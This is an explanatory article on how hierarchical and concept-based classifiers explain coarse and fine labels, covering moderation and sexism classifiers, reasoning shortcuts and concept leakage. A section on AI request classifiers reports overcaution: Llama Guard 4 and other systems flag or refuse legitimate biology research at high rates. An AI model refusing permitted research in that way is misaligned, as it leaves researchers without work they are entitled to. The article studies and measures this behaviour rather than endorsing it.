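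Yablo argues that redness can explain why Sophie pecked even though the scarlet color was enough to make her peck, because being red is part of being scarlet and so the two do not compete. Similarly, a classifier can flag a comment because the comment is hostile, even if its exact words are enough to produce the flag.

If the classifier responds to hostility of any kind, even a correct "threat" label is more specific than the real reason for its prediction. A wrong "insult" label is then wrong only about a detail that made no difference, like calling the scarlet target crimson when the pigeon pecks at any red. But Yablo also imagines a pigeon trained to peck at crimson. If that pigeon pecked at scarlet because it mistook it for crimson, a trainer who wanted it to peck at red would be satisfied, then surprised when it ignored a brick-red target. Similarly, a classifier could catch a threat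 only because it resembled an insult, and miss threats that don't resemble one.

In this example, many people would accept both "it pecked because the target was red" and "it pecked because the target was scarlet", so the strong claim that only one is true is doubtful. The weaker claim, that "red" is the better explanation, is enough for comparing explanations of a classifier.

A related objection is that whether scarlet mattered depends on what would have been there instead. Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target but not at a green one. Removal tests have the same ambiguity, so a tester should try more than one replacement. In the comment to @sam, the tester would first replace "damn it" so that it can't produce a flag by itself, then try replacing the threat with an insult and with something harmless. If the classifier flags the insult and allows the harmless version, a threat in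 particular wasn't necessary for the flag.

Even this result could come from a classifier that responds to hostility in general or from one that has separate detectors for threats and insults. Testing the classifier on a kind of violation absent from its training data can help distinguish the two, because a general detector is more likely to catch it. Hase and colleagues tested their image classifier on unfamiliar classes for a similar reason. One of their examples is recognizing a handgun as a weapon when all the weapons in the training data are rifles.

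The analogy is weakest when the members of the coarse category have little in common. Shades of red look alike, but threats and spam may share nothing except that a website forbids both. A classifier can't learn one general cue for such a category, so it has to recognize each kind separately. If it flags a threat as spam, it's more likely that the wrong detector responded, so the original argument has more force.

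### Near misses and unrelated labels

An error in the fine category is reassuring when the wrong category and the right one depend on much of the same evidence. In the taxonomy by Kirk and colleagues, "threats of harm" covers posts whose writers express a wish or intention to harm women, while "incitement and encouragement of harm" covers posts that encourage others to do it. A classifier that confuses the two may well have detected the talk of harm and misjudged who would carry it out. Mistaking a threat for "condescending explanations or unwelcome advice" is more worrying, because those two labels share little evidence.

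Distance in the taxonomy is only a rough guide to whether a classifier found the right words. Gendered slurs count as "aggressive and emotive attacks" if the writer uses them to attack women, and as "casual use of gendered slurs, profanities and insults" if not. These labels belong to different broad categories, derogation and animosity, though the same word can be evidence for both. "Backhanded gendered compliments" also belongs to animosity but shares very little vocabulary with casual slurs. A classifier could therefore find the right words and still choose a label far from the correct one in the taxonomy, or rely on the wrong words and choose a label close to it.

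Sometimes a classifier gets the fine category wrong because the right one isn't on its list. If "rifle" is the only kind of weapon listed, a classifier that has to give a fine label to a handgun can do no better than "rifle". Hase and colleagues add a step that estimates whether an image belongs to any of the known kinds within its coarse category, so that their program can answer just "weapon". A moderation system could similarly report "breaks the rules, kind uncertain". Without that option, a wrong fine label may be due more to a gap in the list than to a fault in the classifier's reasons.

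A flag with an unrelated label may still be sound. In a system with separate outputs, the part that names the rule may be broken while the part that flags comments works well. A developer can use the label to decide where to start testing, and the removal test to check whether the same fault affects the flag.

### Interpretable at one level, both or neither

A classifier is interpretable at a given level if people can get an understandable and faithful account of what produced its labels at that level. Testing one comment isn't enough to establish this, so the following conditions have to hold across a varied set of comments, including some with redundant cues.

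| Interpretable at | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The coarse level only | Removing the evidence named in the explanation changes the flag, and replacing one kind of violation with another leaves it in place. Nobody has an explanation of the fine label that passes a removal test. |
| Both levels | Each label has its own explanation that passes a removal test, and users know whether the fine scores contribute to the coarse verdict. |
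| Neither level | Removing the evidence named in the explanations changes the labels no more than removing unrelated words, or the explanations are too obscure for people to use. |

None of these conditions requires the fine category to be correct. A top-down model could classify an ambulance as a pickup and still be interpretable at both levels, if the prototypes it displays were the real basis for both decisions. Hase and colleagues say one advantage of their design is that people can see at which level a prediction went wrong. They also say that experts must check whether the prototypes are meaningful in their own field, so the design does not guarantee that people will understand them.

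Even a summing classifier could be interpretable only at the coarse level. Hostile words might reliably raise the total for the three violations, while the split between "insult", "threat" and "harassment" followed no explainable pattern. The website could then show users the words that led to the flag, but it should not tell them that the classifier flagged their comments as insults. For some decisions the coarse level is enough. Hase and colleagues give the example of a person who can't tell whether an object is a pistol or an assault rifle, but can respond appropriately after learning that it is a gun.

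If the flag and the fine label are separate outputs, the label could have a faithful explanation while the flag has none. A moderator would then know why the program wrote "insult" but not why it removed the comment, and the user is likely to ask about the removal.

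## How often classifiers get the coarse category right and the fine one wrong

Kirk and colleagues write that the combined labels in the 2023 contest in detecting sexist posts show whether a post is sexist "and for what reason". The results show that naming the kind of sexism was much harder than detecting it, but not how many correctly detected posts would have been assigned the wrong kind.

### Sexist posts and their kinds

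The contest used 20,000 posts, half from Reddit and half from the social network Gab. Three trained annotators labeled each post, and experts settled the larger disagreements. In the first task, competing systems classified posts as sexist or not. In the second and third, they sorted sexist posts into four broad categories and 11 fine ones, respectively. The best macro-F1 scores were 0.87 on the first task, 0.73 on the second and 0.56 on the third.

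These scores are on different scales. About three quarters of the posts are not sexist, so a program that always answers "not sexist" gets an F1 of 0.86 for that class and 0 for the other, which averages to 0.43. A program that always picks the most common of the 11 fine categories gets an F1 of 0 for the other ten, and its average is 0.03. The last column below adjusts for this by dividing the best system's lead over the baseline for each task by the largest possible lead.

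| Task | Test posts | Always the commonest class | Best system, 2023 | Share of possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 4,000 | 0.431 | 0.875 | 0.78 |
| Four categories | 970 | 0.159 | 0.733 | 0.68 |
| 11 categories | 970 | 0.032 | 0.561 | 0.55 |

The drop is smaller after this adjustment, but it remains. The tasks also scored different posts. A system's fine score is based on all 970 posts in the sorting tasks, including some it would have missed as a detector.

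The ten best detectors all failed on the same 162 posts, about 100 of which were sexist. Of those sexist posts, 41 percent belonged to "animosity", the category for implicit sexism, compared with 34 percent of all sexist test posts. Threats and incitement made up 9 percent of both the shared misses and the sexist test posts, so these figures give no sign that they were easier to catch. The organizers had expected threats to be easier because people usually make them in explicit language.

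Some of the fine errors may be disagreements about the label. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025), in *Explaining Matters*, counted how often the three annotators had agreed on each fine category in the test set. All three agreed on a third of the posts in "casual use of gendered slurs, profanities, and insults", the highest rate, and on none of the 16 threats of harm. Over the whole set, the counts work out to full agreement on about 18 percent of sexist posts. A classifier that chooses a different fine category from the official one may therefore match the choice of one of the annotators.

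Later systems have improved on the 2023 scores without closing the gap. Khan and colleagues used a language model to write extra training examples from the category definitions, and combined several classifiers by vote. They report gains of 1.5 points on detection, 2.5 on the four categories and 4.1 on the 11. *SafeSpeech* (2025) presents a moderation tool that contains the same voting system. It compares that system with the 2023 winner and reports a similar gain on the fine categories, which would put the score at about 0.60.

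A newer system, described in *When in Doubt, Consult* (Alajmi and Pergola, 2025), mostly improved the coarse label. A small model classifies the cases where its confidence is high. The rest go to a language model that generates arguments in several roles, such as linguist and psychologist, and another model then makes the final classification. This added 3.9 points on detection and 1 point on the four categories. The paper reports no gain on the 11 finer categories.

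A 2026 contest on sexist memes has the same basic structure, with finer labels only for sexist memes. According to *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026), a meme can belong to more than one of five categories. This seems wise, since the earlier annotators rarely agreed on a single category. The two contests use different data, so their scores can't be compared.

### Flags on requests to AI systems

Companies that run AI systems often use a separate classifier to screen users' requests. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports an August 2026 test of six such classifiers on 73 biology tasks, of which 33 concealed a hazard and 40 were legitimate research. The best classifier got 58 percent of the tasks right, while a program that accepted every request would have got 55 percent.

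Three of the classifiers name a category when they flag something. When they correctly flagged a threat, they often named a category unrelated to the hazard, such as copyright or sexual content. Llama Guard 4, a model from Meta, has a weapons category that covers biological weapons. It cited that category 34 times on legitimate work and 3 times on real threats. These are probably counts of runs, because LatchBio ran each task three times and the model refused only 22 of the legitimate tasks. When the model caught a threat, it usually cited abuse of a code interpreter. LatchBio suspects that it was reacting to a script or data file in the request.

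Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 25 of 33 (76 percent), but it also flagged 55 percent of the legitimate tasks. A program that flagged 55 percent of all tasks at random would have caught about 18 threats, and with so few tasks, the difference could plausibly be luck. It makes little sense to ask whether a particular flag had a good reason until somebody has shown that the model can distinguish threats from legitimate tasks.

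The test has other limits. LatchBio makes software for biologists, so it has an interest in showing that classifiers obstruct legitimate research. It also wrote the tasks with a partner and acknowledges that they differ from some of the classifiers' training data. Only Llama Guard 4's list of categories includes biological weapons. The other classifiers may have given unrelated labels because their lists lacked a suitable category, but that would not excuse their missed flags.

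The benchmark from which LatchBio took the tasks gives similar evidence about complete AI systems. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Systems that refused more hazardous tasks generally also refused more legitimate ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates. The researchers think the refusals depended mostly on the wording of a request, since the hazards were in the attached data.

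In another August 2026 study, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) attribute weak category scores to the categories themselves. They tested an older Meta model, Llama Guard 3 8B, and a range of much smaller classifiers. Of the prompts that Llama Guard blocked, 99.3 percent were harmful, but its macro-F1 over seven categories of harm was only 0.556 on a balanced part of the same benchmark.

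The contrast between those figures is smaller than it looks. The full benchmark held 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, so a program that blocked everything would have been right 90.6 percent of the time. The Meta model also let 26 percent of the harmful prompts through, and each miss lowers the score for that prompt's category. da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that every model called harmful prompts safe more often than it put them in the wrong category, so much of the low category score comes from coarse errors.

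The researchers base their case against the categories mainly on "harmful advice". Every model did badly on this category, with an F1 of roughly 0.20 on the full benchmark, whether it had 4 million parameters or 8 billion. The models tended to misclassify harmful advice either as "safe", treating it as ordinary advice, or as "illicit acts", based on the crime it was about. The researchers conclude that the definition is at fault and would put advice on committing an act in the same category as the act itself.

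This is plausible, but the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. The smaller classifiers learned from labels produced by Llama Guard 3 8B, so they would have inherited its errors even if the category were well defined. The researchers also converted the benchmark's labels from other category systems without checking the result against human judgment. The pattern of confusion is better evidence because it shows which categories the models failed to separate. Asking several people to sort the same prompts would test the definition more directly, as the annotator counts do for the sexism categories.

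### Different parts of the same photograph

Researchers can compare where in a photograph the evidence for the coarse and fine labels seems to lie. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* for FGN, a network trained to sort photographs into 30 coarse and 120 fine classes, with a separate output for each level. They made a heat map for each output using Grad-CAM, a gradient-based feature attribution method. They then measured how much the two maps overlapped and how closely their values matched inside the shared area.

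| Which labels were right | Overlap of the heat maps | Correlation in the shared area |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Coarse only | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Fine only | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The maps were least similar when only the coarse label was right. In one example, the coarse output responded to a chimpanzee, while the fine output missed the details that would have identified it. One would expect this if the coarse label had its own evidence and the fine output failed separately. In that case, one can infer little from the fine error about the reasons for the coarse label.

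These results call for caution because they varied a lot between photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.40 for the correlation in the coarse-only group. Gradient methods have also failed some tests of faithfulness, so the maps may not show what the network used. The two levels should also differ somewhat, since the whole body helps distinguish a bird from a plant, while head color may distinguish two hummingbirds. Park and colleagues accept this but argue that both levels should focus on the same object.

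They built a network, H-CAST, that works this way. It divides a photograph into small regions, predicts the fine label from them, then merges the regions into larger ones and predicts the coarse label. H-CAST got both labels right on 84.8 percent of the test photographs, compared with 68.5 percent for FGN. Part of the gain comes from using a more modern type of network. A network of that type scored 73.0 percent without the regions or an extra training term that rewards consistent labels. The two additions therefore helped when used together, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

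### Stopping when the evidence runs out

A classifier can avoid some fine errors by declining to give a fine label. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a bird classifier that can do this. It represents every species by the same small number of visual features. Bronzed and shiny cowbirds share all but one of their features, and the bronzed cowbird's red eye distinguishes them. In one test photograph of a bronzed cowbird, the eye was pale and hard to see. The classifier found the features of a black bird but almost no sign of a red eye, so it returned a set of similar black birds that included the correct species.

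The user chooses how often the set should contain the correct species. The researchers set aside ten photographs of each species and used them to calculate how much the classifier must widen the set to reach that rate. The rate is guaranteed only on average over many photographs, so the set for any one photograph may not contain the correct species.

| Target rate for including the right species | Average number of species in the answer |
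|---|---|
| 88% | 1.22 |
| 90% | 1.73 |
| 92.5% | 2.94 |
| 95% | 9.05 |

When it had to name a single species out of 200, the classifier was right 85.3 percent of the time, against 86.6 percent for an ordinary network. Raising the chance that a set of species includes the right one by a few points requires few extra species at first, then many more. A standard method that adds species by their scores, without requiring them to share features, needed only 2.41 species on average to reach 95 percent. Its sets are smaller but harder to describe than a coarse category that a person can understand, such as "one of these black birds."

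Park, Wang and Yu's *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (CVPR 2026) compares two rules for when their classifier should stop predicting finer labels. The classifier predicts labels at three levels, such as dog, hound and a particular breed. One rule stops it when the probability of the next label falls below 0.9. The other stops it when the next label contradicts the one above it, for example when "megalith" follows "dog".

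| Level | Reached with a correct label, probability rule | Reached with a correct label, contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 89% | 94% |
| Middle | 73% | 84% |
| Fine | 48% | 63% |

The probability rule often stops too early because similar breeds share the probability between them. A classifier might be sure that a dog is a hound but give two hound breeds a probability of 0.45 each. The table favors the bolder rule, however, because it counts correct answers without subtracting wrong ones. The same classifier gave contradictory labels to 18.6 percent of the photographs and got all three levels right on 63.2 percent. On the remaining 18 percent, the three labels were consistent but at least one was wrong, and the contradiction rule can't catch those mistakes. A moderation system that labeled a threat "breaks the rules: insult" would pass the same check, since an insult does break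 the rules.

### Scoring the two levels together

The most direct measure of the gap is fine accuracy among correct coarse answers. In the invented test of 100 comments, the classifier flagged 17 of the 20 rule-breaking comments and named the right rule for 13 of them, which gives 13/17, or 0.76. For classifiers with two levels, the figure follows from the published scores:

- fine accuracy among correct coarse answers = share with both labels right ÷ share with the coarse label right

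FGN got the coarse label right on 77.5 percent of the photographs and both labels right on 68.5 percent, so about 12 percent of its correct coarse labels came with a wrong fine label. For H-CAST, the figures were 90.2 and 84.8 percent, so the share was about 6 percent. The share grows when the fine categories are harder. On a collection of 10,000 species, H-CAST got the order right on 89.7 percent of images but the order, family and species all right on only 64.9 percent, so about 28 percent of its correct orders came with a wrong family or species.

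This measure excludes the classifier's coarse errors, so a classifier that flags very few items can score very well. If the invented classifier had flagged only the 12 insults it labeled correctly, it would have scored a perfect 1.0 while missing every threat. A report that uses this measure must therefore also give the coarse accuracy.

Another measure is the number of steps between the predicted and true labels in the hierarchy. Going from "insult" to "threat" takes two steps, through "breaks the rules". Going from "threat" to "allowed" takes three. The invented classifier made four errors of two steps and five of three, an average of 2.56 steps per error. Researchers call this average the severity of the mistakes. If a developer corrected the four threats labeled as insults, the average would rise to 3 even though the classifier had improved, because only the three-step errors would be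 left. Averaging over all 100 comments avoids this problem, since the same correction would lower the score from 0.23 to 0.15.

The distance between two labels also depends on how the tree's designers grouped them. The best systems in the sexism contest often confused aggressive attacks with the casual use of slurs, and descriptive attacks with gender stereotypes. Each of these confusions counts as four steps, although the labels in each pair rest on similar evidence. Confusing an aggressive attack with a descriptive one counts as only two steps.

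The strictest scoring rule counts a text as correct only if every label is right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) applies this rule to models that check a text against several policies at once. The larger model's answers matched the official ones on every policy for 46.3 percent of texts. It had an F1 of 82.9 percent on an older moderation dataset, but the gap between the two scores is not an error rate, because the data and the measures differ. All-or-nothing scores also fall quickly as labels are added. A model that was right 93 percent of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would get all ten right only about 48 percent of the time.

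All-or-nothing scoring suits a system whose users need the whole answer, but it hides whether the classifier got the coarse or the fine category wrong. A comment wrongly labeled "insult" and a threat that the classifier let through both score zero. In a two-level hierarchy, the all-or-nothing score is the coarse accuracy multiplied by the fine accuracy among correct coarse answers, so readers can calculate it if both accuracies are published.

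Wintermute and colleagues apply a milder version of the strict rule to refusals. In part of their benchmark, an AI system must judge whether a task is too dangerous to accept and pick the kind of risk from a list. A correct refusal earns credit only if the system names at least one risk that a human reviewer also chose. This rule would deny credit to a model that refused a biologically hazardous task on copyright grounds, but not to one that refused because of an alarming word and then picked the right risk.

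## Correct labels reached through wrong concepts

A concept bottleneck model first computes scores for concepts such as "curved beak", then computes the label from those scores alone. The reasons it displays are therefore steps in its calculation, unlike those of a system that names a risk separately from its refusal. If a model's structure can guarantee a faithful explanation, it should do so here.

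### From concepts to a label

Suppose a moderation model of this kind is given the message "I will find where you live and bring soup". A neural network scores the concept "addresses a particular person" at 0.9 and "announces harm" at 0.8. A second part combines these into a score for "threat" of 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 − 4 = 1.0. If the alternative label scores 0, the softmax gives "threat" a probability of 0.73.

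A moderator who sees that the comment announces no harm can set that concept to 0, which lowers the score for "threat" to −2.2 and its probability to 0.10. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats interventions as a test of whether a model uses its concepts as an expert would. If the model does, its labels should become more accurate as people correct more concepts.

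Developers usually train the model on examples with both concept and final labels. They can train the second part on the correct concepts or on the first part's scores, or they can train both parts jointly. In joint training, errors in predicting the final label also change how the network scores the concepts. Some versions have separate concepts for coarse and fine labels, as in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

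Neurosymbolic predictors, a related family, use a rule written by people to turn concepts into a label. For example, a driving program might have to stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The network that detects the concepts usually learns from the final labels alone, because labeling every concept is expensive.

### Every digit wrong and every answer right

Consider a program that looks at two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and must say whether they differ. A network reads the digits and a fixed rule compares them. During training, the network learns only whether the final answer was correct. It can therefore learn to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

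| True digits | Digits as read | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Same | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Different | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Different | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Same | Yes |

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues trained such a program 20 times in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025). It learned to give the right answers in every run, but in 11 of them it had swapped the digits.

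This is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define the term through the probability that a program gives to the correct label. For an input x, a label y and a set of concept values c:

- P(y given x) = the sum of P(c given x) over every c from which the rule derives y

The goal of training is to maximize the average logarithm of this probability over the training examples. A reasoning shortcut is an assignment of concepts that reaches the maximum but does not match the true concepts. When the digits are 0 and 1, a program that is certain of "1, 0" gives "different" a probability of 1, the highest possible. More examples of the same kind can't correct the program, because it makes no labeling errors on them.

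The shortcuts can be counted if the classifier always reads a given combination of true concepts the same way. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts the classifier reads, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. A reading scheme α fits the data if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training examples. The true reading is one such scheme, and the rest are shortcuts.

A network that reads the two digits together can read each "same" pair as either "same" pair and each "different" pair as either "different" pair, and still label every pair correctly. That gives 2⁴, or 16, possible schemes, of which 15 are shortcuts. If one network reads each digit separately, it has only four options: read both correctly, swap them, always output 0 or always output 1. The last two would label every pair "same", so the swap is the only shortcut left. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato,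 Morettin and colleagues, 2025) works through both cases.

The explanation "the digits are 1 and 0, so they differ" accurately records the calculation, since the program did assign those values and compare them, but it gives the digits the wrong names. Jacovi and Goldberg require a model to behave as people will assume from its explanation. Their requirement applies here because anyone reading the explanation would assume that the first image shows a 1.

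Swapping the two names would repair the digit program, but someone would first have to know that they needed swapping. Renaming won't repair the driving program if its "red light" concept responds to both red lights and pedestrians and no other concept tells them apart. The program still stops whenever it should, but its explanation for stopping for a pedestrian is that there was a red light. If someone reuses its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may fail to stop for pedestrians.

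### When shortcuts exist and what removes them

The possible shortcuts depend on the rule, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the network's design. A shortcut can arise only if the rule gives the same label for different concepts and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong ones. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rule, such as when swapping 0 and 1 leaves the label unchanged.

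Changing the network can be enough to prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained three types of program to determine whether three binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. All 30 well-trained programs they kept of each type had learned shortcuts, but none did when the network had to process each digit separately and in the same way. On sums of two handwritten digits, the same change reduced the share of programs that learned shortcuts from between 83 and 100 percent to zero. Both training sets contained every combination of digits, so gaps in the data did not cause the original shortcuts.

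The remedy works for three digits because swapping 0 and 1 in all three turns an odd number of 1s into an even one. With two or four digits, the swap doesn't change whether the number of 1s is odd or even. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports high label accuracy and 50 percent concept accuracy in a four-digit version.

Gaps in the data can make shortcuts possible again. In another test, Marconato and colleagues used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The network read each digit separately, but it could swap even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right. The table shows F1 scores for the labels and the concepts, for one type of program per task.

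| Task | What training used | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, 16 of 100 pairs | Labels only | 0.981 | 0.003 |
| | Labels and some concept labels | 0.981 | 0.002 |
| | Labels and a penalty for neglecting some digits | 0.819 | 0.539 |
| | All of these | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| Sums and products, a few pairs | Sums only | 0.995 | 0.000 |
| | Products only | 1.000 | 0.761 |
| | Both | 1.000 | 0.998 |
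| Driving decisions from real scenes | Labels only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| | Labels and concept labels | 0.682 | 0.605 |

The combination that worked well on the 16 pairs raised the concept score of another type of program only to 0.415, so it is not a general solution. Asking for sums and products together worked for all three types. A network that reads a 4 as 3 and a 5 as 6 gets their sum right, but its product is 18 instead of 20. On that pair alone, it could still read the 4 as 5 and the 5 as 4. The driving result is less clear, because better concepts came with slightly worse labels and many of the concept labels needed for left turns were wrong.

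Labeling concepts directly is the most dependable remedy, and it does not always require many labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that when the final labels fit more than one way of matching images to digits, one labeled image per digit can settle which is right, because it shows what each digit looks like.

When nobody can tell which of two readings of the concepts is right, a program can still give probability to both. On the digits 0 and 1, it could give "0, 1" and "1, 0" a probability of 0.5 each, and so give "different" a probability of 1. A program that treats the two digits as independent can't do this. If it gives each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1, each of the four pairs gets a probability of 0.25, so "different" gets only 0.5. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network to score whole pairs and spread its probability over all the pairs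 that fit the label. It got the labels right and split its probability evenly between the two readings.

A rule may permit shortcuts that never appear. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained programs on arithmetic with handwritten digits and found 94 right answers based on wrong digits in 40,000 evaluations. All 94 occurred when the product was zero, because once one digit is 0 the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, every shortcut occurred with 7 instead. The theory and the network's design also allowed wrong digits for twelve other answers, but none occurred. Symmetries accounted for about 70 percent of the shortcuts that did occur. Counting possible shortcuts therefore shows where to look for problems, and comparing a trained program's concepts with the true ones shows whether it has any.

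### Scores that contain more than their names

A score labeled with a concept can convey information beyond that concept. Suppose two bird species both have curved beaks, and a network gives "curved beak" a score of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. A person reading the scores would conclude that both birds have curved beaks, but the part of the network that predicts the species can learn that 0.97 means the second species.

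This is called leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure two kinds separately. Write I(A; B) for mutual information, which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Leakage about the label and leakage about other concepts are then:

- I(score for a concept; label) > I(the true concept; label)
- I(score for a concept; another concept) > I(the true concept; the other concept)

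In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of extra information in CUB, the standard test for concept bottleneck models. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One paid worker per photograph recorded which visual attributes were present. Most later research uses a simplified version with 112 concepts, in which a majority vote on each concept gives every photograph of a species the same labels.

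These class-level labels agree with the workers' records for individual photographs in about 82 percent of cases, and in only 84 percent where the workers were most certain. They may disagree because a leg is hidden, or because a male has markings that most photographs of the species lack. Some disagreements are the workers' errors, as they sometimes recorded the color of a tail that was out of the frame.

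Because of this mismatch, a high concept score does not show that a model reports what is visible in the image. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would score about 82 percent against the class-level labels, but the two standard models in the audit scored about 95 percent. The easiest way to score that high is to recognize the species and fill in its usual attributes, whether or not they are visible. A model that did this would infer the curved beak from the species, although its explanation presents the species as inferred from the beak.

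To test how well the concepts alone could identify a bird, the researchers next gave several simple classifiers the workers' records without the photographs. The best one named the species correctly 37.5 percent of the time, while published concept bottleneck models exceed 70 percent accuracy.

They describe 37.5 percent as a reference, not a limit. Because only one worker annotated each photograph, errors in the records may hide information that the true concepts contain. The records also mark each concept only as present or absent, while a network can detect how curved a beak is and legitimately use that. The gap is a reason to look for other sources of accuracy, but it doesn't prove that a particular model ignores its concepts.

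### What the bird models rely on

A concept embedding model gives each concept a score and a list of numbers, and predicts the label from the lists. People who inspect only the scores therefore miss part of what the label depends on. The audit's model of this type predicted the species correctly 76.9 percent of the time, while a linear probe given only its concept scores was correct 69.7 percent of the time. When the researchers trained the model on the workers' records instead, the figures were 67.5 and 52.2 percent. A probe given the lists closed most or all of the gap.

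An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no such bypass, so any extra information has to come through the scores. To find out how it does, the researchers varied how much of each 224-pixel-wide photograph a visual feature could depend on. They trained the networks only to predict concepts, then measured how well a linear probe could predict the species from the scores.

| Area each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species named from the scores |
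|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the network to patches of 33 pixels removed much of the information about species and lowered concept accuracy by about five points. Training this network jointly on concepts and species raised the species figure again, from 43 to 55 percent, and cut concept accuracy to 70.6 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the local networks differ from the original in more than patch size. Very small patches also can't show a wing pattern or the shape of a bird, so some of the lost information is about the concepts themselves.

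The result for 33-pixel patches is close to the 37.5 percent reference, which might suggest that the scores now contained only what their names say. The researchers checked this by finding the patch that produced each concept's highest score. They counted how often it lay within about 34 pixels of the body part in the concept's name:

| Part named in the concept | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on the workers' records |
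|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on class-level labels, the network often used the head to score body, wing and tail concepts. The head is a good predictor of the species, and the species determines every one of these labels. Training on the workers' records reduced this reliance on the head, but the network located tails and legs almost as poorly as before.

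Blurring parts of the bird supported this account. In the patch-based model trained on class-level labels, blurring the head lowered head-concept scores by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring another part lowered that part's concept scores by only 0.135. In the concept embedding model, blurring the part a concept names lowered that concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, little more than blurring a random area did. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases, and the changes in concept scores did not explain why.

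Even when the model computes its "yellow wing" score from the bird's head, the score is often correct. A correct score passes any check against the input, as does a written reason that accurately describes a threat when "@sam" caused the flag. The bottleneck guarantees only that the score affected the label, not that the model used the wing to compute the score.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that eliminating leakage would often make these models useless, because most lists of concepts are incomplete. A list is complete only if, once the concepts are known, the rest of the image provides no further information about the label. If a model has to recognize reptiles and "scales" is not on the list, it either gets that information from outside the listed concepts or makes more mistakes.

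One proposal is to accept leakage if it is "benign", meaning that the extra information makes up for what the concepts omit, and that the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, developers can set all the concepts to their correct values during training and penalize the model for any wrong labels it still gives.

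One experiment used the same bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 unlabeled numbers alongside its concept scores identified the species correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for a stricter model designed to prevent leakage. Its concept scores were almost as accurate as the stricter model's, with an AUC of 93.7 percent against 93.9. Of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species, an average of 4.3 matched the stricter model's top five. Two separately trained copies of the stricter model shared 4.5. Without the special training, the leaky model shared only 2.0.

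This is good evidence that a model can use extra information without neglecting its listed concepts, but weaker evidence about what the concept scores respond to, since a model can score wings accurately using features of the head. The stricter model may also have had leakage. With 22 concepts, it beat the 37.5 percent accuracy achievable from the workers' records of 112 concepts, and one likely reason is that its scores also contained cues to the species.

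The two sides disagree less than you would expect from their papers' titles. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, and want researchers to identify its source before attributing the model's accuracy to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leaky model explains its predictions only in part, but argues that even a leak-free model can't explain everything if its list of concepts is incomplete. That is a fair defense as long as users know the explanation is partial, which they can't tell just by looking at a list of 22 concepts that omits 500 other inputs.

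### Correcting a concept by hand

When a program relies on a reasoning shortcut, correcting one of its concepts can make a correct label wrong. Suppose the program that swaps digits is given 0 and 1, classifies them as 1 and 0, and correctly outputs "different". If a user corrects only the first digit, the program compares 0 with 0 and outputs "same". The user has to correct both digits to get the right label back. In the driving program, a user who sees a pedestrian and no traffic light might delete "red light". The car will then go unless the user also adds "pedestrian".

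With leakage, the effect of correcting a score depends on where the extra information is. If it is in the score's exact value, replacing 0.97 with 1 removes the information about the species along with the error. If the score for "yellow wing" really tracks the head, the rest of the model has learned to treat that score as evidence of a species, so a user who corrects it after looking at the wing supplies information the model never learned to use. The bird audit did not test corrections directly, so this last effect is inferred from where the scores came from.

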